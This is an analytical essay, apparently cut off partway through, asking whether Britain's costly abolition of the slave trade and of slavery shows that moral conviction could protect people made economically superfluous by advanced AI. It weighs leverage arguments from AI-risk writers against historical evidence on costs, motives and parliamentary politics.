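# What British abolition can show about protecting economically superfluous people under advanced AI

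## Why people may need economic leverage, and how British abolition challenges that view

British abolition was the process by which Britain ended its trade in enslaved Africans and then slavery itself in most of its colonies. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807. A second Act, passed in 1833, ended the legal status of slavery from August 1834 for over 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean, but required the majority to keep working for their former owners under an arrangement called apprenticeship. Full freedom came in 1838. By then the Royal Navy had begun intercepting slave ships, including foreign ones, and it continued until 1867. Historians often use "abolition" only for the end of the trade and "emancipation" for the end of slavery, but "British abolition" covers both.

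If AI and robots come to do nearly all paid work at lower cost than people can ("advanced AI"), most people would become economically superfluous, meaning that nobody would pay them enough for their work to live on. Several writers think such people would be in danger even in a very rich country, because states and companies treat ordinary people well largely out of need for them. British abolition looks like a counterexample, because a rich state gave up profits and spent public money on behalf of people who had no vote in its elections and little power over it.

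### The leverage argument

Economic leverage is the power people have because others need their work, taxes, purchases or military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what it does. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, states and cultures mostly deliver what people want, but that this is "neither automatic nor inherent". People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them unintentionally, because the systems cannot run without them. Someone who wants coffee can get it because farmers, shippers and baristas all want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. In the United States, wages have made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Kulveit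 and his co-authors think the unintentional influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

States depend on people in much the same way. They need taxpayers, so they have a reason to keep the population productive. They need soldiers and police, who may refuse an order or stand aside while others bring down the government. They also need officials, who use their judgment when applying the law. On this view, much of what looks like generosity in modern government began as necessity. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, gave an example in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk. Drawing on the political scientist Allan Dafoe, he said Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because musket armies were outcompeting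 knights and ill-armed peasants, and musketeers needed some schooling. He said the elite disliked the idea but had to accept it.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the point to companies in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They write that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley firms offered stock options, free meals and laundry because a dissatisfied engineer could leave for a competitor.

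Advanced AI would take this bargaining power away. If machines do the work, firms gain nothing by training or keeping workers, and strikes do them no harm. If taxable income comes from AI companies, a government can neglect schools without losing revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine expect that share to grow until state finances resemble those of Norway, which gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75 percent. If drones and software do the policing, no police officers are left who could refuse an order. Drago and Laine call the result the "intelligence curse", in which powerful actors who draw their wealth from AI lose the incentive to invest in people.

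"Gradual disempowerment" refers more broadly to the loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture together, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces people in each of them. Competition drives the process, since a company or country that keeps people involved out of kindness falls behind one that does not. Duvenaud summed up the central concern by saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

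Kulveit and colleagues doubt that taxing the machines and sharing the money would be enough, because people would then depend on the state instead of the economy. A population that lives on public payments and contributes no revenue has lost one source of leverage over the government, while the government has gained leverage over the population. Anyone who proposes this remedy has to explain why a state in that position would keep paying.

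### How strong the incentives are

The main present-day evidence for the leverage argument comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or minerals instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Many of them serve their people badly, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. The pattern has large exceptions, which some versions of the argument overlook. For example, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which uses the argument to support taxing AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty.

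Oman is an exception to this pattern. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's welfare state by the threat of revolt, which made it prudent for the ruler to share. Norway, the other famous exception, was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen.

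These exceptions weaken the leverage argument less than they seem to, because people in both countries had other kinds of power even though their economic leverage was weak. Omanis could frighten their sultan, and Norwegians could vote out their government. Neither country is an example of the powerful looking after people who could do nothing to them, as British abolition is supposed to be.

None of these writers claims that incentives settle everything. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine call the pull of incentives "not absolute" and describe cultures and institutions as strong forces with a lot of inertia, though they expect incentives to shape societies in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene. Duvenaud admitted to having no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent share of the wealth. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin,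 argued that if AI replaced every worker in Britain, the country's culture and its people's preferences would keep it from cancelling elections at once. Duvenaud mostly agreed about the short run and expected gradual erosion. The two disagree about how well moral and cultural commitments can protect people who are no longer needed, and for how long.

Slavery shows that Duvenaud's line about being needed is too strong as it stands. Caribbean planters badly needed enslaved workers, yet life in the cane fields was about as bad as life gets. The planters could compel the work, and while the trade lasted they could buy replacements for the people who died from it. Being needed protects people only when they can refuse, can leave, or are hard to replace. The leverage argument survives this correction, but it has to rest on people's leverage rather than their usefulness.

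### The argument from abolition

Laine, who writes on the intelligence curse, lists abolition among the great moral advances of modernity on his blog No Set Gauge, alongside women's rights and equality before the law. In the same essay, he attributes the fortunes of the average person to technology, particularly to whether the weapons and industries of the day make elites depend on the masses. British abolition does not fit this explanation if Britain freed enslaved people for reasons other than a new dependence on them.

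Other writers have come closer to using abolition as a reply. *The AI Takeover, or Lack Thereof*, an undated student opinion piece in The Michigan Review, starts from American slavery in 1860, when $800 bought a young man's labor for life but would not have covered three years' wages for a free white laborer. It argues that people ended slavery even though it made economic sense, and that they could likewise refuse to let machines replace them. This doesn't show that people would support those whom a technology has already displaced. The American case is also a poor test of conviction, because ending slavery there took a civil war.

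Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, look to British abolition for lessons for the campaign against animal farming, whose intended beneficiaries have no bargaining power at all. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to theories of gradual disempowerment on broader grounds. He argues that their proponents picture a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when we should expect conflict and organised resistance. He uses historical analogies to illustrate recurring patterns and does not base a forecast on any one of them.

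No full statement of the inference from British abolition to people displaced by AI has turned up, so the following version is a reconstruction.

1. The people enslaved in British colonies lacked leverage over the British state.
2. Protecting them was costly to Britain.
3. Moral conviction caused Britain to protect them.
4. The protection was real.
5. The same cause could work for economically superfluous people under advanced AI.

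The conclusion is that moral conviction can protect people who have no economic leverage.

The first two premises are meant to rule out rival explanations. If the enslaved could not force Britain to act, and Britain lost by helping them, then neither fear nor greed explains much, and conviction is the most likely remaining cause. The third premise therefore depends on the other two. The more leverage historians find that the enslaved had, or the more they find that Britain profited, the less there is for conviction to explain. The enslaved had no vote and the law treated them as property, but they did rebel, so even the first premise is open to challenge. On the second, the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape put Britain's loss at almost 2 percent of national income a year.

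The third premise is the most contested. Ablan (2024) sorts most accounts of British abolition into two camps. In one, selfless campaigners pushed abolition through against the country's economic interest. Eric Williams, a historian and later prime minister of Trinidad, gave the classic statement of the opposite view in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, he argued that modern capitalism had made slavery unprofitable and that self-interest ended it.

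A position between the two camps is possible. Animal Charity Evaluators, which studied the campaign for lessons for animal advocates, concludes that people in 1807 widely regarded slavery as productive. Supporters of abolition expected it to hurt certain trades but not to do serious long-run damage to the economy, and they thought it worth doing for moral reasons. People who think this way act on principle when they believe the economic loss will be bearable, which is a weaker commitment than acting on principle whatever the loss.

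The fourth premise depends partly on which dates are considered. Between 1834 and 1838, formerly enslaved people were legally free but still had to work for their old masters, so an Act of Parliament does not prove that people were protected. Judging that requires evidence of how they lived under the Act and afterwards.

The fifth premise extends the argument from the nineteenth century to the future, and it does not follow from the other four. Slave owners wanted enslaved people's labor enough to take it by force, so a state could help enslaved people, at least at first, by making the owners stop. Economically superfluous people, whose labor nobody wants, need something else from the state, starting with an income.

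### What a single case can settle

Even if all five premises hold, they rest on one country and one long campaign. A single case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, and Adam Smith came close to making that claim about abolition. Quillette's *The Father of Capitalism and the Abolition of Slavery* (2020) recalls that he thought general abolition almost impossible and supposed that societies would keep more slaves as they grew richer. Britain grew richer and did the opposite. The British case would also refute the claim that states never protect people without leverage. But Kulveit, Drago, Laine and Duvenaud think only that incentives usually win in the end, and one exception does not refute that.

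The British case is weak evidence of how often such exceptions occur, because writers choose it for its success and not at random from all populations without leverage. Suppose history contains a hundred such populations, and moral conviction rescues each of them, independently, with the same probability *p*. The chance of at least one rescue is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. At least one rescue is practically certain if *p* is 50 percent, but the chance is also over 99 percent if *p* is 5 percent, and 63 percent if *p* is only 1 percent. A single rescue therefore rules out a probability of zero and counts against a very small one, but it cannot show whether the probability is 5 percent or 50, which is the difference that matters to anyone who expects to be superfluous.

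Estimating how often conviction leads to rescue would also require counting the failures, which are easy to find. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought who expects AI to "massively reduce the leverage of the average human person", gave an example in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. She said that rich countries today let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them fairly little. Her example is as hand-picked as abolition, and rich countries do send some aid. Still, it counts against the view that because conviction once led a country to pay for an expensive rescue, it can be relied on to produce a cheap one.

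Historians can trace how abolition happened in Britain by following who pressed Parliament, what those people controlled and what Parliament wanted from them. They can then ask whether the same conditions would exist under advanced AI. But they cannot easily tell from one case which conditions were necessary, because Britain differed from other slaveholding powers in many ways at once. The conditions that matter most concern the protectors, the people who used their own power on behalf of the enslaved. These were the British antislavery public and its allies in Parliament. If the protectors won because the state needed something from them, then the enslaved were relying on other people's leverage, and an economy that needed nobody's work could take that leverage away too.

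## What abolition cost Britain and why Britain paid

*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that abolition cost Britain an average of about 1.8 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Kaufmann and Pape know of no modern country that has paid more for a moral cause abroad. Most of the estimated cost is trade that Britain gave up, and only a small part is public spending.

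### What the estimate includes

Kaufmann and Pape add up eight kinds of loss:

| Kind of loss | Item | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending | Suppressing the slave trade (naval, diplomatic and legal costs) | 0.05 |
| Government spending | Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost revenue | Customs duties | 0.08 |
| Lost trade | The slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
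| Lost trade | Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost trade | Shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Lost trade | Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Higher prices | Sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |
| | **Published total** | **1.78** |
| | **Actual sum of the rows** | **1.95** |

The two totals differ by 0.17, exactly the figure in the row for exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape may have left that row out because it overlaps with the supplies sold to slave traders, or by mistake. They credit the table to a 1999 work of theirs that is missing from their reference list, so the article alone does not show which. Either total supports the same conclusions.

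Direct spending on suppression and compensation was 0.14 percent of national income, or about 8 percent of the published total cost. Including lost customs revenue, the cost to the Treasury was 0.22 percent of national income. Lost trade made up about three quarters of the total, and higher sugar prices about an eighth.

Lost trade is a real cost to a country, but it is hard to measure. When Parliament stopped a Liverpool merchant from buying captives, he still had his ships and capital and could put them to other uses. The country lost only the difference between what they had earned in the slave trade and what they earned afterwards. A comparison by the historian David Eltis suggests that this difference was much smaller than the table implies. He found that Britain spent nearly as much on suppressing the trade between 1816 and 1862 as it had earlier made in profits from it, according to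 *Britain, Slavery, and Anti-Slavery* (Biggar 2021), a paper that defends the empire's antislavery record. In the table, however, the loss of the slave trade is eleven times the spending on suppression. The periods differ, and the trade might have kept growing, but such a large gap suggests that the 0.55 percent is closer to the trade's turnover than to its profit.

The estimate also depends on a guess about how British slavery would have developed if Parliament had left it alone. British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06 and only 15 percent by 1850. In the 35 years after 1807, output in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 percent, while output in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent. If those competitors supplied the rest of the market, their growth would have cut Britain's share to about 28 percent even if British output had not changed.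 Most of the fall in Britain's share therefore came from growth elsewhere. Kaufmann and Pape think British planters missed out on that growth because they could no longer import enslaved people. This is plausible, but nobody can say how much of the growth they would have captured.

These losses were real, but few people notice missing out on income that they would have earned if slavery had continued, whereas taxpayers can see a bill and object to it. No government ever asked Britons to give up 1.8 percent of their income. Kaufmann and Pape compare their total with the foreign aid that rich countries gave between 1975 and 1996. Excluding aid that recipients had to spend on the donor's own goods, it averaged 0.23 percent of national output, and Norway, the most generous donor, gave 0.81 percent. But aid is government spending, so the comparable British figure is the 0.14 percent that the government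 spent on ending slavery, which is less than rich countries later spent on aid on average.

The table leaves out some costs. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign against the slave trade, mostly of disease off West Africa. Stopping foreign ships led to disputes with France and the United States, and in 1850 to a short undeclared war with Brazil.

Some Britons also knew that they would lose money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to sell less in Africa. Campaign leaders usually played down the cost of each new step, but their opponents publicized it. From 1835 to 1846, duties that favored sugar from Britain's colonies over cheaper slave-grown sugar cost consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then began to remove the preference, and Absell's *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* finds that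 consumers gained considerably.

### The £20 million

The largest single payment was the £20 million that Parliament granted in 1833 as compensation for emancipation. The *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, granted the money to slaveholders, whom it called "the Persons at present entitled to the Services of the Slaves", and the enslaved people received nothing.

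*The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, puts the compensation at about 5 percent of a year's national output, roughly what the 0.09 percent in the table amounts to over sixty years. It also equalled about 40 percent of the Treasury's yearly tax income. According to Anson and Bennett's *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (2022), Britain had never added so much to its national debt outside wartime. That debt was already about 225 percent of national output, and according to Kaufmann and Pape, paying off the compensation was expected to require a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years.

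The government borrowed £15 million from a group of financiers led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore and raised the other £5 million by issuing more of an existing government bond. Taxpayers serviced the debt. Britain had no income tax between 1816 and 1842 and got most of its revenue from duties on goods, so working people paid a good part of the cost. Working-class radicals objected to paying wealthy planters out of their taxes.

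Britain finished repaying this debt only in 2015 because of how it manages old borrowing. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* explains that the government folded the loan into another bond, which it did not have to repay before 1957 and chose to repay in 2015 when it reorganised its debt. The late date is therefore not a sign of how heavy the burden was, though some people take it as one.

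The compensation was also partly a transfer within Britain. Historians at University College London, whose work Anson and Bennett draw on, found that slave owners were spread widely across the country. When the Treasury paid an owner in Bristol, money moved from some Britons to another. The owner had also lost something through abolition, but the payment did not make Britain as a whole £20 million poorer.

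Most abolitionists opposed compensating slave owners because they believed nobody could rightfully own a person. Compensation passed largely because the upper classes still dominated Parliament and did not want to set a precedent for taking property without payment. Marginal Revolution defends the deal as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery, and treats the burden on taxpayers as a sign of generosity. William Wilberforce, who had led the campaign in Parliament, took a similar view on his deathbed, thanking God that "England is willing to give twenty millions sterling for the abolition of slavery".

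Conviction can explain why Parliament freed the enslaved, but the £20 million went to slave owners because property owners had power. The payment is good evidence that the British public would bear a cost to end slavery, but poor evidence that a state will spend heavily on people without leverage, because the slave owners had a great deal of it.

### Whether slavery was already failing

Eric Williams argued that the sugar colonies were already failing when Parliament acted, which would mean Britain gave up little by ending the slave economy. The American historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament turned against it, and that Britain had therefore committed something like economic suicide.

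The trade figures for 1807 support Drescher. British ships carried 52 percent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. That share was rising, and so was the British share of world sugar production. The West Indies accounted for 21 percent of Britain's overseas trade in 1803–07, their highest share ever. By 1833 the islands had lost ground to Cuba and Brazil, which makes Williams's account more plausible for emancipation. But that decline was partly a result of the ban on importing captives, so it cannot explain why Britain imposed the ban.

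Economic explanations of abolition still have support among historians, although Kaufmann and Pape wrote in 1999 that historians regarded the decline thesis as discredited. In 2026 the magazine History Today asked four historians why Britain abolished slavery. Walvin and Radburn, in *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*, both give morality a large role, but Walvin says that the general consensus this century has favored economic reasons. He thinks this consensus overlooks deep changes in British culture. In the same feature, Katie Donington writes that historians still dispute the decline. Exhausted soil was hurting older colonies such as Jamaica, while British Guiana stayed highly profitable to the end. She thinks it unhelpful to treat economic and moral explanations as rivals.

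Radburn's own account combines them by treating slavery as profitable to Britain but no longer essential. When the campaign began in 1787, British traders were shipping around 50,000 Africans a year, and the business was thriving. But trade with India was overtaking Caribbean slavery in importance, so Britain could end it without endangering the empire. British factories could also go on using cotton that enslaved people grew in the United States.

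That fits the bearable loss that supporters of abolition expected in 1807. It also suggests that an elite's values are most likely to protect people when the elite can act on those values without giving up its position. That condition might hold under advanced AI if the AI produced so much that supporting everyone took only a small share of its owners' income. It would not hold if companies or countries were competing so hard that diverting any resources put them at risk.

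Britain may also have had another kind of self-interest in abolition. It had a reputation to rebuild after losing its American colonies. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, writes that reformers in the ruling class came to see abolition as a fitting aim for the empire. He adds that by 1807 Parliament knew the United States was likely to end slave imports the following year and did not want the Americans to take the credit. Radburn argues that abolition later gave Britain a pretext for policing the seas and attacking African rulers who refused to sign antislavery treaties.

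Kaufmann and Pape doubt that such benefits can explain the policy. Britain's naval bases in West Africa were far from its main trade routes and useful for little except stopping slavers. Some became useful when European powers divided up Africa in the 1880s, but nobody could have foreseen that in 1807. The hoped-for growth in other trade with Africa never came. This is a good reply to the claim that Britain expected to make money, but a weaker one to Blackburn, since a government can want prestige even when it brings no profit.

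### The naval patrols

Britain's long effort to stop other countries' slave trading is a better test of motive, because Britain kept paying for it long after the original decision and had several chances to stop. *The Long Campaign* (Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, *Explorations in Economic History*, 2025) uses new archival data to examine how the Royal Navy's patrols grew, whether they reduced the trade, and why Britain kept them going.

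As Marginal Revolution summarises the results, the patrols started small and peaked in the late 1840s and early 1850s at over 14 percent of the navy's fleet. Britain kept ships off West Africa even during the Crimean War, including modern steamships that it could have used elsewhere. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Yet Gwee and Tan found that the patrols had at best a modest effect on the trade. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, slavers carried about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. The large fall came after Brazil, the biggest remaining buyer, passed a law against the trade in 1850. British pressure contributed to that law, since Parliament had in 1845 authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships.

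Gwee and Tan also studied how members of Parliament voted on proposals to end the patrols. They found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the main factor explaining who voted to keep them. The patrols brought Britain no direct economic benefit, so this is some of the best evidence that conviction shaped policy.

Politicians may have supported antislavery measures out of conviction, or because the voters who could remove them did. Kaufmann and Pape give more weight to the voters, arguing that governments usually found it safest to give antislavery voters what they wanted. They also point to habit and prestige. By 1850, when the Commons rejected a motion to withdraw the African squadron, the Foreign Office had run a slave trade department for almost thirty years, and some leaders thought that giving up would embarrass the country.

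The votes also concerned a fairly small sum. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that all suppression spending averaged 0.05 percent of national income. Lester, a historical geographer, quotes a campaigner for a naval memorial who claimed that in the 1840s the squadron took half of the naval budget and 2 percent of national output. That would put the cost of the whole navy at 4 percent of output. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Kaufmann and Pape's estimate, or with Gwee and Tan's figure of 14 percent of the fleet. The 2 percent looks like Kaufmann and Pape's estimate of the total loss, including lost trade, wrongly applied to the navy. Parliament voted on principle to keep paying for the patrols, but those votes don't show whether it would have paid anything like 2 percent.

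### For whose sake the campaigners acted

Britain may have acted from a moral conviction that was not mainly concern for the enslaved. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons already thought slavery wrong because it violated a universal right to liberty. Yet Kaufmann and Pape find no substantial movement against it before the early 1780s, so believing in universal rights was not enough to make people act.

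They attribute the change to religion. The movement drew its core support from Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists who worshipped outside the established Church of England. The law shut them out of universities and various public offices and made them pay tithes to the Church. In the Caribbean, planters harassed Dissenting missionaries and sometimes killed them, and the Church of England owned two plantations on Barbados. Many Dissenters came to see planters, aristocrats and bishops as parts of one corrupt establishment, so their attack on slavery was also an attack on that establishment in Britain.

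Many also believed that God punished whole nations for their sins, and some took the loss of the American colonies as proof. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen asked why England faced war and possible revolution, and told his readers to look for the sources of God's anger in Africa and the West Indies. Campaigners who believed this could answer complaints about the price of sugar by arguing that slavery would ruin the country.

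The campaigners' aims for freed people fit this account. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the campaigners knew little about African cultures, respected them even less, and hoped to turn freed people into pious Christians and docile, productive workers. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that concern for foreigners is almost never enough by itself to make a society accept high costs. In their view, a costly moral effort abroad is most likely when it is part of a program of reform at home. It also needs a bargain with politicians who do not share the campaigners' conviction, which they call a "saintly logroll".

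This evidence may not reflect campaigners' own motives, because much of it comes from sermons, pamphlets and speeches they wrote to persuade other Britons. Someone who cared about enslaved people for their own sake would still have had good reason to tell an indifferent audience that England was in danger. Walvin describes abolition as part of a broader turn against cruelty that also changed British attitudes to harsh criminal punishments, the treatment of children and blood sports. Children and animals could offer reformers nothing in return, and hostility to bishops does not explain why people wanted to protect them.

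The two accounts give different reasons to rely on elite values. If a general dislike of cruelty drove abolition, the same feeling could extend to anyone whose suffering becomes visible, including people who lose their livelihoods to machines. If national self-reform drove it, displaced people would need protectors who believed that neglecting them would corrupt or endanger the protectors' own society. Those protectors might then provide help that suited their own idea of a good life instead of the help displaced people wanted. Displaced people would be in an easier position than enslaved people in one respect, because most of them would be fellow citizens of the people deciding what to do. British campaigners had to persuade the public that slavery thousands of miles away was a stain on England.

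### Whether the movement had to arise

The British case is more reassuring if rich, literate societies tend to develop such convictions than if Britain developed them by luck. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the movement might never have arisen. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without organising against it. In his account, this changed with the American Revolution, when Britons and colonists accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty and defeat left Britain needing to restore its reputation. Opposing slavery became a source of what Brown calls moral capital, a reputation for virtue that people can use for other purposes. If Britain had kept its American colonies, campaigners would also have faced a much larger bloc of slaveholders within the empire.

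In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill builds on Brown's work to argue that economic progress did not make abolition inevitable, and that the world could plausibly have reached modern levels of technology with slavery still legal and widespread. The Netherlands offers some support for this view. It was a rich commercial society, but its antislavery movement was weak, and it kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

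Other explanations of the movement make it look less like an accident. Figueroa and Fouka link it to the Industrial Revolution in *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023), arguing that industrialization gave more power to groups with distinct values and little at stake economically. Walvin points to rising literacy, the spread of print and growing religious nonconformity. If changes like these were enough, a movement would probably have formed eventually even without the American war. France also ended slavery in 1848, during a revolution, and Kaufmann and Pape find that British lobbying did little to bring this about. But France had already abolished slavery in the 1790s and restored it in 1802, which shows that abolition could be undone.

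Both sides could be partly right. Industry, literacy and religion may have made some movement likely, while its timing and strength may have depended on chance. The timing mattered greatly to enslaved people, because a delay of twenty or thirty years could last longer than the rest of a person's life.

If Brown is right, people who expect to become superfluous cannot count on protectors appearing when they need them. They would have reason to organise early, while the outcome is still open, which is close to the lesson MacAskill draws. If Figueroa and Fouka are right, protection is more predictable but depends on who is gaining power. Industrialisation strengthened people who had little to lose from the end of slavery, whereas advanced AI could strengthen its owners, who would lose a great deal by sharing its income.

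## How the campaign moved Parliament

Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 mainly because a new government wanted abolition for reasons of its own, and slavery in 1833 mainly because antislavery voters had helped to elect the House of Commons. Public sympathy came well before either success. Morgan (2010) suggests in *Ending the Slave Trade* that a referendum might have ended the trade as early as 1788, but Parliament took another nineteen years. The campaigners had conviction throughout, but they succeeded once politicians had more to gain by agreeing with them or more to lose by refusing.

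### Petitions and the people who signed them

In 1787 campaigners founded a committee in London to coordinate local groups, and within a year these groups were collecting signatures across the country. No British movement had used petitions on this scale before. Most of the figures below come from Kaufmann and Pape, but the number of petitions for 1830–31 comes from Jones's doctoral thesis, *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (1998).

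| Campaign | Petitions | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 102 | probably over 60,000 |
| 1791–92 | 519 | about 390,000 |
| 1814 | – | 750,000 |
| 1830–31 | 5,484 | – |
| 1833 | 5,020 | nearly 1.5 million |

The 390,000 signatures of 1792 equalled slightly less than a fifth of the number of adult men in Britain. People noticed at the time that more Britons had signed than had voted in the election of the sitting Parliament. The number entitled to vote was higher than the number who voted, because many seats were uncontested and held no poll. After the Reform Act of 1832, which redrew constituencies and widened the franchise, about one man in seven could vote. The signatures of 1833 came to almost twice the number of eligible voters, which implies an electorate of roughly 800,000.

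Even if all those voters had signed once, nearly half of the signatures would have come from people who could not vote. The real share was probably larger, since many voters must have chosen not to sign. Women had been unable to sign in 1792, but in May 1833 two Quaker women organised a petition that 187,157 women, none of whom could vote, signed within ten days.

The exact share is uncertain because some people signed more than one petition. Kaufmann and Pape report that 95 percent of all Methodists signed a petition in 1833, but Jones thinks this is too high, partly for that reason. The number of petitions is an even less reliable guide. It rose almost tenfold between 1792 and 1833, while signatures rose less than fourfold, because individual chapels had begun to send their own petitions. The average chapel petition of 1833 around Hanley and Shelton, two pottery towns in Staffordshire,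 had 80 names.

Petitions could not oblige Parliament to act. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, describes a member named Oliphant presenting a petition for immediate emancipation from 3,800 people in and around Perth. He told the House that he feared the consequences of granting it at once. In 1792 the Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the Lords failed to ratify the decision. The French Revolution then made any popular reform look dangerous, and the movement stalled for a decade.

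The 750,000 signatures of 1814 had a more immediate effect. They pushed the government to seek a general ban on the slave trade at the peace talks in Vienna, although other countries conceded little. But that campaign met almost no resistance in Britain because it targeted the French slave trade, which British planters had no wish to protect.

### Why a government backed abolition in 1807

In an ordinary logroll, two factions trade votes, each supporting a bill it cares little about in return for help with one it wants. The abolitionists in Parliament, whom opponents mocked as "Saints", could not do this because they would not compromise on slavery and agreed on too little else to offer a block of votes on other bills. Kaufmann and Pape describe a "saintly logroll", in which a mainstream faction enacts the Saints' program in return for a better reputation or support at elections. They expect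 such deals when rulers fear losing power, when the cause improves the rulers' standing without upsetting the political order at home, and when the Saints could ally with more than one party.

Before 1806 the Saints had about thirty committed members in a House of Commons of 658. The West India interest, planters and the merchants who dealt with them, had between twenty and thirty-six. Most members weren't firmly committed to either side, so the outcome depended on what the government wanted.

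After the prime minister, William Pitt, died in January 1806, a coalition dominated by Charles James Fox's Whigs took office. The Whigs also wanted to reform Parliament and lift legal restrictions on Catholics, but abolition provoked the least resistance. Conservatives could support it to appear responsive to the public without giving up their control of elections, and most of its effects would fall overseas. Lifting restrictions on Catholics was riskier. The ministry fell in March 1807, just as abolition became law, because the king objected to its attempt to open the army further to Catholics. The Saints had needed a government to carry their bill, and this one supported it because it needed a popular reform it could pass.

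Kaufmann and Pape sometimes credit the deal to a Tory elite worried about its legitimacy, but their own narrative better fits a Whig-led ministry seeking an achievement. The opposition was also divided. Morgan notes that some planters in older colonies such as Barbados no longer needed to import people. They stood to gain if abolition raised the price of the people they already held and stopped newer colonies from expanding.

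Historians disagree about how much the public contributed. Seymour Drescher argues that popular pressure played an active part in 1806 and 1807. Jones finds much less of it, and shows that the London committee deliberately kept the campaign quiet. In 1805 the committee called off a planned public meeting, soon after the planters' allies described abolitionism as a remnant of French revolutionary politics. In March 1806 it asked selected supporters to write individually to their members of Parliament and to make the letters look spontaneous.

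The first bill, in May 1806, banned British traders from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies and to those that Britain had recently captured. Ministers presented it as a way to avoid strengthening an enemy. Kaufmann and Pape call this a thin pretense that fooled no one. Jones thinks it fooled the planters' lobby until it was too late, and that a public campaign would have alerted them. The bill passed its final stage in the Commons by 35 votes to 13. Such a low turnout fits Jones's account better than the idea that voters were pressing their members to attend.

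Some candidates faced questions about the slave trade in the general election of November 1806, and in 1807 at least two members said they supported abolition out of duty to their electors. But the most striking result of that election is poor evidence of public support for abolition. Liverpool, the centre of the slave trade, replaced a well-known defender of the West India interest with the abolitionist William Roscoe, which Kaufmann and Pape take as a sign that people there accepted the cost of abolition. Jones found that Roscoe's election handbill did not mention the slave trade and that two leading slave traders had nominated him. Roscoe also spent £12,000, against £7,000 for his two opponents together. When he came home after voting for abolition, sailors attacked his carriage.

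In 1807, the public influenced Parliament mostly through what politicians remembered of 1792. The government already wanted abolition and could be confident that the policy was popular. There is little sign that ministers would have lost office by refusing it.

### How voters forced the issue in 1833

The campaign against slavery itself began in 1823. Its leaders at first asked for better treatment of enslaved people and gradual change, but by 1830 they were demanding full emancipation. Chapels did much of the organising. Each had a building, a weekly audience and a minister who could announce meetings from the pulpit, and they reached villages that no antislavery society had visited. In June 1831 the Agency Committee, a group within the national Anti-Slavery Society, began sending out lecturers, many of them paid. According to Jones, they covered 173 towns in the south and west of England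 in six months.

From 1830 the campaigners also used elections, systematically asking candidates to pledge publicly to vote for emancipation and urging voters to reject anyone who refused. In October 1832 the ministers of six chapels in Hull gave their congregations this advice. In the next issue of the local newspaper William Hutt, one of the candidates, committed himself to "immediate and certain emancipation". By 1845 Hutt was in the Commons criticising the navy's treatment of foreign slave ships. Whether or not he believed in his pledge in 1832, antislavery voters could hold him to it.

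The Reform Act made such pledges more valuable. By the mid-1830s the three largest Dissenting denominations made up about 6 percent of adults, but Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Dissenters were 21 percent of the electorate after 1832. Many were townspeople, artisans and small farmers who had just gained the vote. In the 1830 and 1832 votes that historians can identify, Dissenters favored the Whigs over the Tories by margins from 70–30 to 97–3. Wesleyan Methodists, who were over 8 percent of the electorate, usually leaned conservative but voted mainly on slavery in these years.

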